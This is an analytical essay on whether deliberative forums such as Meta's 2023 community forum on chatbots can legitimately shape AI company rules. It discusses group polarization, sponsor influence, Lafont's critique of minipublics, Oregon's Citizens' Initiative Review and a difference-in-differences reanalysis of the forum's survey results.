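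When software acts as the facilitator, no group gets a more forceful or more sympathetic moderator than another. However, any bias in the software's rules affects every group alike, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. Researchers have run experiments on facilitators, but Sanders's objection concerns how participants judge one another, so it would stand even if facilitators had no effect.

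A recent experiment suggests that manner affects influence even when no humans are in the discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) describes AI agents that deliberate on behalf of individuals. Agents instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence on the resulting policy. This supports Sanders only indirectly, because the agents were not judging anyone's accent or education. In a separate study, 746 people who took part in the process regarded it as useful and fair. Participants' approval is therefore weak evidence that everyone had equal influence, and so are the ratings of at least 8 out of 10 that participants gave Meta's forum.

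### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Under Sunstein's theory of group polarization, like-minded people who discuss an issue together tend to end up with a more extreme view, in whichever direction they already leaned. A group that is slightly wary of AI agents, for example, should become warier.

The first evidence came from experiments in which management students considered risky choices, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. Twelve of the thirteen groups made a riskier decision than their typical member had favoured beforehand. When the students then gave their private opinions again, 39% had moved towards risk and 16% towards caution. This is relevant because deliberative polls also rely on the opinions people give privately after discussion. Later studies found that groups whose members started out cautious became more cautious.

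One cause is that members hear more arguments for the majority's view than for the minority's. Suppose there are five good arguments for constantly reminding users that a chatbot is a bot, and five good arguments against. In a group of ten, eight people favour the reminders and two oppose them, and each person offers one randomly chosen argument for their own side. On average, the group will hear 4.2 different arguments in favour and 1.8 against. Even if nobody is pressured or misled, a member who weighs these arguments fairly will move towards the majority, because the group will not have heard most of the opposing arguments.

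The other cause is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and be seen by others, as holding a certain position relative to the group. Someone who thinks she is more careful about AI than most people may discover that everyone in the room is just as careful, and take a more cautious position to stay apart from the average. Sunstein reports that learning other people's positions without any discussion produced about half as large a shift as discussion did. He adds that this is not conclusive evidence of social comparison, since people may treat others' opinions as evidence about the right answer rather than as a standard to keep up with.

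Some positions are also easier to argue for, whatever the group thinks at the start. In a study of mock juries by Sunstein and two colleagues, discussion raised punitive damages against companies above the typical juror's figure whenever that figure was more than zero. Most law students in a follow-up experiment agreed that higher awards were easier to argue for than lower ones. Sunstein calls this rhetorical asymmetry. Requiring an AI agent to ask for permission may have a similar advantage, since few people want to argue against a safeguard. Rhetorical asymmetry would move all groups the same way, whereas polarization would drive groups apart if they started with different leanings.

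Organisers of deliberative polls reply that they assign people to groups at random, so participants do not sort themselves into like-minded circles. This helps, but some groups will still be lopsided. If the public is evenly split, about 11% of randomly drawn groups of ten will have at least eight people on the same side. If 70% of the public holds a view, 38% of groups will have at least eight people who share it. Randomly drawn groups tend to have the same majority as the public, and the theory predicts that discussion will then enlarge it. Random assignment is more useful for research, because groups that differ only by chance allow a fair test of whether the initial leaning affects where people end up.

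Briefing materials are the more direct remedy, because they supply arguments that the group would not have thought of. In Meta's forum, the software took each group through the pros and cons of every proposal. Sunstein accepts that Fishkin's groups do not polarize systematically, and attributes this to the materials. But he sees polarization in some of Fishkin's American results, such as the rise from 70% to 85% in support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support. When a minority view gained ground, as when support for making divorce harder rose from 36% to 57%, he suggests that the cause was chance, the materials or particular group members. Because these explanations can fit almost any result, testing the theory requires comparing small groups within the same event, which Luskin, Sood and colleagues have since done.

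Sunstein thinks polarization is a problem for people who value deliberation because it leads to correct answers, but not for those who value it only as a fair way to decide. That exception seems too generous. Fishkin and Luskin's standards require arguments to be answered with contrary arguments, and a group that hears four arguments on one side and two on the other falls short of them. An AI company that defends its rule by pointing to a fair procedure would then have to show that the discussions were balanced, and not just the briefing pack.

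### When a company pays for the forum

Participants may also give the answers they think the organisers want. An institution hosts them for a weekend, treats them well, and then asks for their opinions. Participants in Meta's forum left with a better opinion of AI, as a sceptic would expect when an AI company is the sponsor. But people who learn that a technology is useful would also think better of it. Separating the two explanations requires a follow-up survey by a body that participants do not connect with the company, or an otherwise identical forum under a different sponsor's name.

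*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines deliberative democracy projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. It describes why each company commissioned its project, the project's purpose and remit, how the deliberation worked and what came of it. The remit and the outcome deserve as much attention as the discussion, because a company can leave the discussion entirely to academics and still control what people talk about and what happens to their answers.

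Meta kept considerable control over both in 2023. It chose the four countries, all with many Meta users, and its staff helped set the topics. Democracy Technologies reports that there was no prior agreement on follow-up, and that some participants were unsure why the company was consulting them. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called it "a fair question" how people could know that a company would use the results. OpenAI had similar freedom in 2025, when it decided through an internal review which amendments drawn from public input to adopt. Governments often promise only to consider a citizens' panel's recommendations, but voters can punish a government that ignores them.

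Control over the remit can change what participants come to think. A company decides whether to ignore the results only after the final survey, so that freedom can't change participants' views, but it does let the company cite the findings it likes and leave out the rest. Publishing the data is a good remedy for this selective citation. Chang and colleagues published the ratings of every proposal and the control group's averages, so outsiders can check which findings a company omits. Publication does less to address concerns about the discussion. Researchers need answers broken down by small group and a record of the arguments people heard to investigate those concerns, and Chang and colleagues left the analysis of participants' arguments to later reports.

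Having several sponsors dilutes any single company's influence, but the companies share some interests. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* lists better "product market fit" among the benefits of the 2025 forum, along with trust and legitimacy among users. One of the forum's two guiding questions, as Meta lists them, was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?", which presupposes that agents have value. The organisers share some of these aims. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* announces a 2026 symposium on the obstacles people face in adopting AI and on strategies for addressing them. These examples show that the organisers and sponsors see low adoption as a problem to solve, while some members of the public may see it as a sensible choice. They do not show that the lab slanted a briefing.

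Panels with public sponsors raise similar worries. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed two citizens' panels in Brussels, one on virtual worlds for the European Commission in 2023 and one on AI for Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in 2024. Participants saw demonstrations that resembled a trade show, and the panel on virtual worlds held one session inside a virtual world built for the purpose. Petit and Oleart argue that the framing and the process led participants towards existing EU policy, which favours investment in new technology and partnerships with private companies. They call this "citizenwashing", meaning that an institution creates the illusion of acting on the public's behalf.

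Their observations show how organisers could have steered the panels, but they don't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. The panels' recommendations were largely in line with EU policy, which could be the result of steering or of participants finding the policy sensible. A second panel that began with demonstrations of how the technology fails, or with testimony from people it had harmed, would have made a useful comparison.

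Meta's results count against the crudest suspicion, that sponsors get whatever they want. Relative to the control group, participants in all four countries became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and the shift was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. A company that profits from data is unlikely to have engineered that shift. But participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States became significantly more willing to allow the practice if users were informed and could delete their history, a rule that a chatbot company can easily accept. Both shifts are compatible with honest learning, and also with an agenda that made using the data with safeguards seem like the reasonable compromise.

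### No view is free of influence

Supporters reply to all of this that initial views are products of influence too. By the time people answer the first survey, they have seen advertisements, news stories and films about AI, and most have used a chatbot. In a discussion of romance that Democracy Technologies observed, the first speaker brought up *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI voice assistant. Leaving people's views alone therefore means accepting earlier influences, some of them paid for by companies with large marketing budgets.

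The control groups in Meta's forum support part of this reply. Between the two surveys, among Germans who did not deliberate, support for letting people use chatbots in their relationships without the other person knowing fell by almost 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among Americans who did not deliberate, support for letting AI assistants give answers that some people might find offensive fell by about the same amount. With dozens of proposals in four countries, chance will produce some changes of this kind, and answering the first survey may have produced others. Even so, the initial answers were not a stable baseline, since some changed without deliberation.

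The reply refutes the view that the first survey is the public's authentic voice, but it doesn't show that a particular organiser's influence is acceptable. Although jurors arrive in court with opinions they picked up from newspapers and friends, this doesn't entitle the prosecutor to brief them in private. Courts restrict who may influence a jury, let the other side answer, and keep a record so others can check what happened. Forums need comparable protections, whatever influenced participants beforehand.

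A forum should also meet a higher standard than everyday influences. Advertisements, news reports and friends often contradict one another, and people can ignore them. A forum gives everyone the same materials over a single weekend, and its organisers then present the answers as what the public would think if it were better informed. An error in the briefing can therefore end up in the rules for a product with millions of users, presented as the public's informed view.

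Still, everyday influences on views about AI may not cancel out, since the companies that sell chatbots can spend far more on promoting them than critics can on warnings. A forum that gives the critics equal time could then be fairer than no forum. This argument is most convincing when the organiser is independent of those companies. A company that advertises a chatbot and also helps to choose the questions at a forum about it influences people before the first survey and again between the two surveys.

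## The case that a changed few cannot speak for an unchanged public

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that the views participants reach in a forum are not the public's views, even when the forum is fair and the participants are well informed. She made this argument in a 2015 article, *Deliberation, Participation and Democratic Legitimacy*, and later in the book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. Lafont supports deliberation and thinks it generally improves people's judgement, so proof that a forum went well does not refute her argument.

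### How a sample stops resembling the public

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, Lafont (2017) grants for the sake of argument that a random sample mirrors the population when it first meets. Her case against letting the sample decide can be put in six steps.

1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can endorse the rules they live under as their own, for reasons that others have offered them.
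2. A random sample resembles the public because its members arrive with the same spread of views.
3. Deliberation changes the members' views and leaves everyone else's as they were.
4. The more the members change, the less their views match the public's.
5. The members still disagree at the end, so people outside cannot assume that they would have sided with the majority.
6. Anyone outside who has to accept the majority's conclusion is therefore deferring blindly to people who may not share their views and do not answer to them.

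Lafont concludes that minipublics with the power to decide would make a political system less democratic, even if they decided well. She calls it "usurpation" when participants who have deliberated claim to be the voice of the people. This usurpation is also harder to spot than when a politician makes a similar claim, because the participants started out so much like everyone else.

The third and fourth steps are awkward for organisers. Deliberation has to change participants' views, since otherwise an ordinary poll would do, but if it changes them a great deal, the participants no longer mirror the public. Fishkin himself has written that a deliberative poll "leaves the rest of the population largely untouched".

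The fifth step relies on people wanting different things. Someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite, and a representative sample includes people from both sides. A citizen could read the minipublic's reasons and find out which side they agree with. But Lafont points out that the citizen would then be trusting their own judgement and would no longer need to trust the minipublic.

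Supporters could stop claiming that a minipublic mirrors the public and defend it only because it reaches better answers. Lafont asks why, in that case, it should consist of ordinary citizens. Organisers might get better answers by adding foreign experts, or by excluding people with a bias, as courts do when they select jurors. The same reasoning would justify replacing elections with minipublics. An AI company that wants the best-informed rule for financial agents could likewise ask security engineers and consumer lawyers. Supporters can reply that experts have no special insight into how much risk people should accept for convenience. That is a good reason to ask people who resemble the users, but supporters must then claim again that these people still resemble the users after deliberating.

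### What authority does a hypothetical view have?

Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think under good conditions, and that a government has to follow some majority. His example is a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, held when the government was considering replacing its pay-as-you-go pensions with individual investment funds. Ordinary polls put support for the change at close to 70%. Among the participants, support fell from 69% to 29% once they had considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. Other citizens could understand that reason, so they did not have to follow the participants blindly, and most of them had not taken part in the ordinary polls either.

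An outsider can also learn something from the size of the change. Support for the pension reform fell by 40 points from 69%, so at least 58% of the participants who initially supported it must have stopped doing so. A supporter who stayed at home could infer that they would probably have changed their mind too. Lafont says the opposite conclusion is in principle "equally possible", which is too strong if it means equally likely. But the odds are often less clear than in Japan. In Meta's 2023 forum, at least 43% of the Americans who initially wanted a chatbot to disclose in every response that it was a bot gave up that view. A user who wants constant reminders can't tell from this figure whether they would have been more likely to keep their view or drop it. They may also have unusual reasons for it, such as having once mistaken a bot for a person, in which case the average is a poor guide.

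Even a good chance that someone would agree if better informed is not permission. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because the patient would probably have agreed. If the patient is awake and refuses, the surgeon can't go ahead on the ground that a better-informed patient would have said yes, and has to explain the operation and ask again. A hypothetical view can stand in for an actual one that is missing, but it has much less authority against a view that someone holds and understands.

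The same distinction applies to questions about AI. Many of Meta's German participants had no answer at first on edgy chatbots, so a developer who follows the views participants held after deliberation overrides few firm convictions. But German opposition to romance with chatbots held steady, so a developer can't tell opponents outside the forum that deliberation would have changed their minds.

In 2010 the organisation America Speaks held town hall meetings on the federal deficit while a government commission was considering cuts to Social Security, the American public pension system. Large majorities of the public already firmly opposed cuts, even to reduce the deficit. *The “America Speaks” Forums and Public Opinion about Social Security* (Sides, 2010) quotes a paper by the political scientists Jacobs and Page, who urged the commission not to treat such forums as a measure of "true" public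 opinion. Page also complained, in *Final Thoughts on the America Speaks Forums*, that the organisers had made no serious effort to recruit a representative group. A representative sample would have met that complaint, but it would not have given the commission a mandate to cut benefits that most people wanted to keep.

Fishkin also compares a deliberative poll to a jury. If jurors voted both before and after the trial, nobody would base a conviction on the first vote. This shows why the second vote is better, but not where the jury gets its right to convict. That right comes from the law that appoints the jury, and a defendant can usually appeal. Participants in an AI forum have no comparable appointment, and users have nowhere to appeal.

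Fishkin accepts part of Lafont's criticism. He calls a minipublic on its own a second-best solution, because it combines deliberation with equality (everyone has the same chance of selection) but leaves out mass participation. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday when citizens would be paid to deliberate in local gatherings of about 500. If nearly everyone took part, hardly anyone would have to follow the conclusions of a discussion they had missed. Fishkin now thinks that online groups with software facilitators could make mass deliberation much cheaper.

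The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign backed by several dozen organisations, is a smaller effort to widen participation. It wants community assemblies as well as global deliberation to feed into international AI governance. In September 2026 it scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit that communities could use to hold their own assemblies. More people would deliberate, but those who turn up to a local meeting about AI are unlikely to be typical of their neighbours. Fishkin himself warns that open meetings draw more people but are less representative.

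### A minipublic as a trusted proxy

People rely on others' judgement all the time without feeling that they have given up their own. In 2015 the political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil suggested that a minipublic could serve as a "trusted information proxy" for busy voters, because its members are ordinary people who have studied the question and have no agenda to promote. Lafont agrees that participants are less likely than politicians or lobbyists to have hidden motives, but she denies that this means they share the voters' values.

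The idea requires people to trust minipublics, and many don't. Már and Gastil surveyed 1,561 people in California, Massachusetts and the Portland area of Oregon for *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics* (2021). A quarter trusted minipublics to decide on behalf of the wider public, 39% did not, and the rest were unsure. Republicans trusted them less than Democrats did. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people of colour trusted them slightly more than white people did, and poorer people more than richer ones.

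Már and Gastil gave 554 Californians randomly varied descriptions of a citizens' panel. Mentioning random selection, four days of discussion or independent experts did not raise trust. Mentioning that the panel had heard advocates from both sides lowered it slightly, by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Organisers consider balanced testimony one of their main safeguards, but it may have reminded respondents of ordinary partisan politics.

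Who takes part seems to matter more. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,308 people in which involving a minipublic could make a decision seem considerably more legitimate. Minor biases in its membership substantially reduced this gain, and larger ones could eliminate it.

### Do other citizens change their minds?

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review has tested, with real voters, whether a minipublic's work can reach people who did not take part. Under a 2009 law, a panel of 18 to 24 registered voters spends five days examining a proposal on an upcoming statewide ballot. The panel hears from advocates and experts, then writes a one-page statement of key findings and arguments for and against the proposal. The state prints the statement in the official guide it sends to voters.

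In 2010 a panel reviewed Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and jail terms for repeated drunk driving. Only three panelists ended up on the side that wrote the arguments in favour. *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (Gastil and Knobloch, 2021) describes an online experiment with people who had not yet voted or read the voters' guide. The researchers randomly assigned them to see nothing, a letter introducing the guide, the official summary and cost estimate, or the panel's statement. Among respondents who had decided how to vote, about two thirds in each of the first three groups supported the measure, compared with 40.5% in the group that read the panel's statement.

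Már and Gastil ran similar experiments on three measures in 2018. In Portland and Massachusetts, they compared people who saw only the official guide with people who saw both the guide and the panel's statement. In California, people saw either the guide or the statement.

| Measure | Panel's own vote | Official guide only | Panel's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing bond, Portland area | 8 for, 12 against | 54% for, 27% against | 36% for, 49% against |
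| Rent control, California | 12 for, 8 against | 28% for, 40% against | 33% for, 34% against |
| Hospital staffing, Massachusetts | 7 for, 10 against | Average −0.23 | Average −0.21 |

The averages run from −1 (everyone against) to 1 (everyone for). Voters in Portland and California moved towards their panel's position, but the California shift was just short of statistical significance and the two Portland groups had only about 70 people each. Massachusetts voters did not move. The panels' votes support Lafont's fifth step, since about 40% of each panel's members disagreed with its majority after studying together for days.

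Other experiments have had similarly mixed results. In two telephone surveys of 400 people each, Boulianne (2017, *Mini‐publics and public opinion*) told some respondents about a minipublic, and support changed for some policies but not others. Ingham and Levin's *Effects of Deliberative Minipublics on Public Opinion* is a survey experiment on Social Security reform. Már and Gastil call the overall evidence mixed but count this experiment among the studies in which information from a minipublic influenced people.

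It matters for Lafont's argument whether readers deferred to the panel or were persuaded by what it wrote. In the 2018 experiments, people who distrusted minipublics moved about as much as people who trusted them. In 2010, most Oregon voters who had read a statement did not know which side the panel had taken, and a majority said its vote made no difference to them. The panel seems to have influenced people mainly as a source of information and arguments, which doesn't look like blind deference and doesn't fit the idea of a *trusted* proxy very well either.

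However, learning facts does not fully explain the shifts. Massachusetts readers did better on a factual quiz but did not change how they meant to vote, while Portland readers changed their votes without doing better on the quiz. The Portland readers may have responded to arguments the quiz did not cover, or sensed which way the panel leaned from the order of its findings.

Across many panels, though, readers did learn. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 panels in five states, with 10,872 respondents. People who read a panel's statement judged factual claims about the measure more accurately than people who saw the official guide or nothing. Gains were similar for men and women and at every level of education, but slightly smaller for Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents. Among white respondents, the share who were confidently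 correct was about ten percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers, compared with seven points among Hispanic respondents.

Ársælsson and Gastil reply to Lafont that the Oregon process gives voters knowledge and takes no authority away from them. This is true, but only because a public vote follows, and the process informs only the voters who read the review's page. In the last week of the 2010 campaign, 42% of likely voters were at least somewhat aware of the review, and Measure 73 passed with 56.9% of the vote.

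### Users who never took part

AI companies don't hold a public vote after a forum. A user may first encounter a rule when a chatbot refuses a request or stops repeating that it is a bot, without hearing the arguments that persuaded the participants. The rule may then seem alien even to someone who would have supported it at the forum.

It is easy to mistake participants' conclusions for public opinion. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), the associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, summarises two Meta forums with 1,500 participants by saying that "people are open to various use cases" of chatbots if they are properly informed. Siu may be right that others would conclude the same after deliberating, but most chatbot users have not been through that process.

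The participants may also have differed from other users from the start. Few of the people the Swiss organisers wrote to were willing and free to attend the assembly. A weighted lottery can correct for age or education, but not for whatever makes someone willing to spend four days talking about AI. People who find the subject dull or distrust the organisers still have to live with the results. Minipublics elsewhere have often had too many older, male and highly educated members. Germann found that this kind of imbalance could make a minipublic lose legitimacy in other citizens' eyes.

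Lafont's argument needs some changes before it applies to companies. She is concerned with laws, which people must obey, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can often change a setting or use a competitor's product. Companies therefore need less justification for rules about tone than a state needs for a criminal sentence. But opting out is harder for an employee whose firm chose the software, or for someone who receives messages from another person's AI agent.

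Lafont also compares minipublics with decisions by the whole citizenry. But without a forum, a company's staff would write the rules, and users did not choose the staff either. Siu compares forums with this alternative, describing rules that a small group settles "behind closed doors". In that case, a forum takes no power from the public, and its participants may raise objections that the staff had missed. Lafont's argument therefore gives a company no reason to stop consulting people, but it does give critics a reason to object when the company presents the outcome as the public's decision. The same applies to surveys without deliberation, such as OpenAI's, if the company alone decides what to do with the answers.

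The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects public participation in AI on broader grounds. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) argues that the case for involving more people in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment, is weak. He would leave the task largely to existing political institutions. Lafont wants far more citizens to take part, so the two agree on little except that a small forum can't supply democratic authority by itself. Legislatures have that authority and can require a chatbot to disclose what it is, but they are unlikely to settle the many smaller choices in a model specification. Companies would still make those choices without a public mandate.

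Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common objections to democratizing AI rest on misconceptions. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. That disagreement matters here because an objection to involving everyone in every decision does not count against asking a few hundred people for advice.

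### The risk of following opinion as it stands

A developer who rejects considered views as unrepresentative still has to write some rule. A rule based on initial views would build in the kind of misunderstandings about chatbots that were common at the start of Meta's forum. Fishkin thinks policymakers with only ordinary polls face a bleak choice between listening to people who have not thought about an issue and ignoring them.

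Lafont wants minipublics to address the public, so that actual opinion can change. She doesn't want officials simply to obey uninformed opinion. A minority could use a favourable result to challenge the majority, by showing that a representative group came to share its view after studying the question. This would restart the debate, and everyone would still be free to reject the result.

Lafont's reason is partly practical. The philosopher Philip Pettit had proposed having a commission that included ordinary citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit anger over a shocking crime to demand harsher punishment. Lafont answers that lasting protection comes from settled public opinion. She argues that European politicians could not easily bring back the death penalty after such a crime, because an overwhelming majority of citizens firmly reject it. Convincing only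 the members of a commission leaves everyone else as easy to manipulate as before. Similarly, if a company allowed chatbot romance because a forum approved of it, while most users remained opposed, a single scandal could lead the company to reverse the rule.

Public opinion on a moral question can take decades to settle, but AI companies release new models several times a year. Lafont's argument leaves open which rule should apply in the meantime, and any rule a company chooses will suit some people's present views better than others'.

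Oregon's one-page statement suggests a partial remedy. A company could show a forum's findings, with the arguments on both sides, to a fresh sample of users and ask for their views. If those views moved towards the participants' position, the company could cite some actual agreement and would rely less on a claim about what people would think. If they did not, the participants may have changed their minds because of the discussion itself, or because of the kind of people who agreed to come.

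## How far views about AI moved, compared with people who did not deliberate

Meta's 2023 forum offers the best evidence on how far deliberation moves opinions about AI, because Chang and colleagues published average answers for both the participants and the control group. In 122 of 144 comparisons, participants moved less than half a point relative to the control group, mostly on scales from 0 to 10. The clearest changes were in views about stored conversations.

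### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 4,000 people in each country and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. A third said yes. YouGov then assigned these volunteers to the forum or the control group.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
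| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Controls who answered both surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

The controls had also volunteered, which is a strength of the design. If the researchers had compared participants with the general public, they could not have told whether a difference in views came from the forum or from the kind of person who volunteers for one.

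However, only 39% of the people YouGov invited attended, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a questionnaire, so the participants were probably keener than the controls. Of the people it invited, YouGov sent the second survey only to those who attended. If it had also surveyed the 2,429 who did not, the researchers could have compared everyone invited with everyone in the control group. That comparison would understate the effect on those who attended, but if people were originally assigned to the two groups at random, differences in who attended could not bias it. Chang and colleagues do not say whether the assignment was random.

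Chang and colleagues conclude that the weighted results are "generalizable to the general population". But weighting by traits such as age and education cannot correct for differences in interest in the subject, and fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed took part.

### What participants learned

Participants answered five factual questions before and after the forum. The briefing materials contained all the answers. The table gives the share who were right afterwards, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

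| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 45.2% (+5.4) | 45.1% (+4.9) | 63.0% (+3.2) | 76.0% (+6.9) |
| Challenges of using chatbots | 26.3% (+3.2) | 43.4% (+12.6) | 46.6% (+13.2) | 63.4% (+12.2) |
| How chatbots work | 36.5% (−1.7) | 49.4% (+5.5) | 46.8% (+6.3) | 37.3% (+7.8) |
| What a hallucination is | 32.7% (+7.4) | 60.0% (+20.5) | 45.5% (+16.4) | 49.6% (+15.6) |
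| What data language models train on | 27.3% (+4.4) | 41.3% (+13.6) | 21.2% (+8.3) | 24.4% (+4.9) |

Scores rose in 19 of the 20 cases. On questions with a single correct answer, gains tended to come with fewer "don't know" answers, so Chang and colleagues suggest that participants were mostly learning new information rather than correcting false beliefs. Even at the end, a majority answered correctly in only four of the 20 cases.

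There are no control-group figures for the quiz. People who couldn't define "hallucination" may have looked it up afterwards, and the control group had the same chance to do so. This is unlikely to explain a 20-point rise among Germans, but it could explain rises of three or four points.

### Subtracting the control group's change

One proposal was that chatbots should use past conversations to offer the best experience "even if the user is not informed". Participants rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and their support fell in all four countries. A difference in differences compares that fall with what happened in the control group:

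effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

| | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | 5.75 | 5.85 | −1.148 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | 4.43 | 3.98 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | 5.07 | 4.85 | −0.491 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.595 |

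Brazilian participants' scores fell by 1.06 points while the control group's rose by 0.09, so the estimated effect is slightly larger than the participants' change. German participants' scores fell by almost as much, 0.91 points, but the German control group's also fell, by 0.45. Only about half of the German participants' fall can therefore be attributed to the forum, and this estimated effect is not statistically significant. In the United States, the control group's fall was 38% of the participants' fall.

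Ciesla writes in *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling* that the control group's main purpose was to demonstrate that any changes were "a direct result" of the forum. On this proposal, however, the controls in three countries showed that part of the change would probably have happened anyway.

The method assumes that, without the forum, participants would have changed as much as the controls did. Nobody can observe this, but it is more plausible when the two groups start with similar scores. In the United States and Spain, participants and controls began within 0.03 points of each other. In Brazil, participants started 0.67 points below the controls, so the Brazilian estimate needs more caution even though it is the largest.

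In Brazil, overall support fell from 41.6% to 30.2%, and 18- to 24-year-olds account for roughly two fifths of that drop. They made up about 15% of participants, and their support fell by about 30 percentage points. That last figure is rough because the age group included only about 50 people.

### Thirty shifts out of 144

Chang and colleagues calculated a difference in differences for 36 proposals in each of four countries. Of the 144 results, 30 were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the forum had no effect, about seven would be significant by chance. Comparing the 30 with the number of significant changes within each group shows how much using a control group affects the findings.

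| | Participants' own change | Controls' own change | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| Germany | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| Spain | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| United States | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 53 | 13 | 30 |

These counts are for average ratings. The first column includes four changes that Chang and colleagues mark as significant in one table of averages but not in another.

The control groups also changed their answers more often than chance would predict, on 13 occasions against an expected seven. Accounting for this makes the largest difference in the United States, where 16 changes look solid in a simple before-and-after comparison but only four do after the control group's changes are subtracted. Some of the other 12 may still be real effects that were hard to detect, because the subtraction combines the sampling error of both groups and the American control group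 was fairly small.

Thirty significant results is clearly more than the seven expected by chance, but if the forum had no effect on most proposals, close to a quarter of the 30 could be flukes. Ten of the 30 are also significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce one or two. For the United States alone, independent tests would produce four or more significant results out of 36 by chance about 10% of the time.

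The tests also aren't independent, because the same people rated all 36 proposals, many of which overlap. If YouGov happened to recruit Germans who were about to become more relaxed about chatbots, that would affect several answers at once. Chance results therefore cluster, so a total well above seven is less surprising than it would be with 144 unrelated questions.

Agreement between countries is more persuasive, because YouGov recruited the four samples separately. For each of two proposals, support moved significantly in the same direction in three countries. It fell for using past conversations without telling the user, and rose for using them if the user is informed and can delete the history. The probability of this happening by chance for even one of the 36 proposals is below 1%. Support for the second proposal rose relative to the controls by 0.987 points in Spain, 0.567 in Brazil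 and 0.513 in the United States. The rise of 0.33 in Germany was not significant.

Support for other proposals shifted in only one country, or in opposite directions in different countries. Brazilian support for drawing on perspectives from international organisations, even when these conflict with local ones, fell by 0.548 points relative to the controls, while Spanish support rose by 0.491. Both shifts were significant. The two publics may really react differently to the same arguments, but a developer would be unwise to base a rule for either country on one such result.

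### When the control group does the moving

Before the forum, the German participants differed significantly from their controls on 13 of the 36 proposals, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Chance would produce about two. Most of the German gaps were between half a point and one point, about the size of the effects the forum was meant to measure. Chang and colleagues nonetheless call them small, because both groups were on the same side of the scale on each proposal.

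Five of Germany's eight significant shifts closed one of these gaps.

| Proposal (Germany) | Participants | Controls | Reported effect | Expected if half the gap was momentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots limited to friendly companionship | 8.23 → 7.94 | 7.59 → 7.73 | −0.433 | −0.32 |
| Informed users may have chatbot romances | 3.77 → 4.31 | 4.83 → 4.76 | +0.601 | +0.53 |
| Hidden AI help in human relationships | 3.16 → 3.04 | 3.88 → 3.31 | +0.451 | +0.36 |
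| Perspectives from the chatbot's country of origin | 5.14 → 5.65 | 5.49 → 5.49 | +0.505 | +0.18 |
| Information mainly from the user's national organisations | 5.32 → 5.80 | 6.02 → 5.49 | +1.009 | +0.35 |

The proposal on hidden help would let people use a chatbot in their relationships without the other person knowing. Participants became slightly less favourable to it (−0.12), while the controls' support fell further (−0.565). Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' gives +0.451, a statistically significant effect in favour of hidden help. But opposition among the German participants rose from 62% to 64%, so the positive effect does not mean that deliberation persuaded them to accept it.

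The number could still be right. If Germans in general were turning against hidden help that autumn, the forum may have kept participants from doing the same. The other explanation is regression to the mean. A survey answer reflects a person's lasting opinion but also temporary factors, such as mood, a hasty reading of the question or guessing. When a group's average is unusually high, it is normally partly because these factors happened to raise the answers overall. That is unlikely to happen again, so the next average tends to be closer to normal, even if nobody has changed their mind.

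How much of a gap should disappear depends on how closely people's second answers follow their first. For two groups drawn at random from the same population,

expected later gap = r × initial gap

where r is the correlation between the same people's answers in the two surveys. If r is 1, answers are perfectly stable and the whole gap remains. If r is 0.5, half of it vanishes. The groups began 0.72 points apart on hidden help, so with an r of 0.5 the gap would shrink by 0.36 points without any forum, which is most of the reported effect. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to all five proposals. An r of 0.5 is only an illustration, as Chang and colleagues do not give the true figure, but it should be low where people have barely thought about the question.

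On this assumption, regression could account for most of the first three effects, including the increase in support for chatbot romance, which looked like undecided people forming a view. Regression could not account for most of the last two, because it would be expected only to close the gap between participants and controls, and the participants started below the controls and finished above them.

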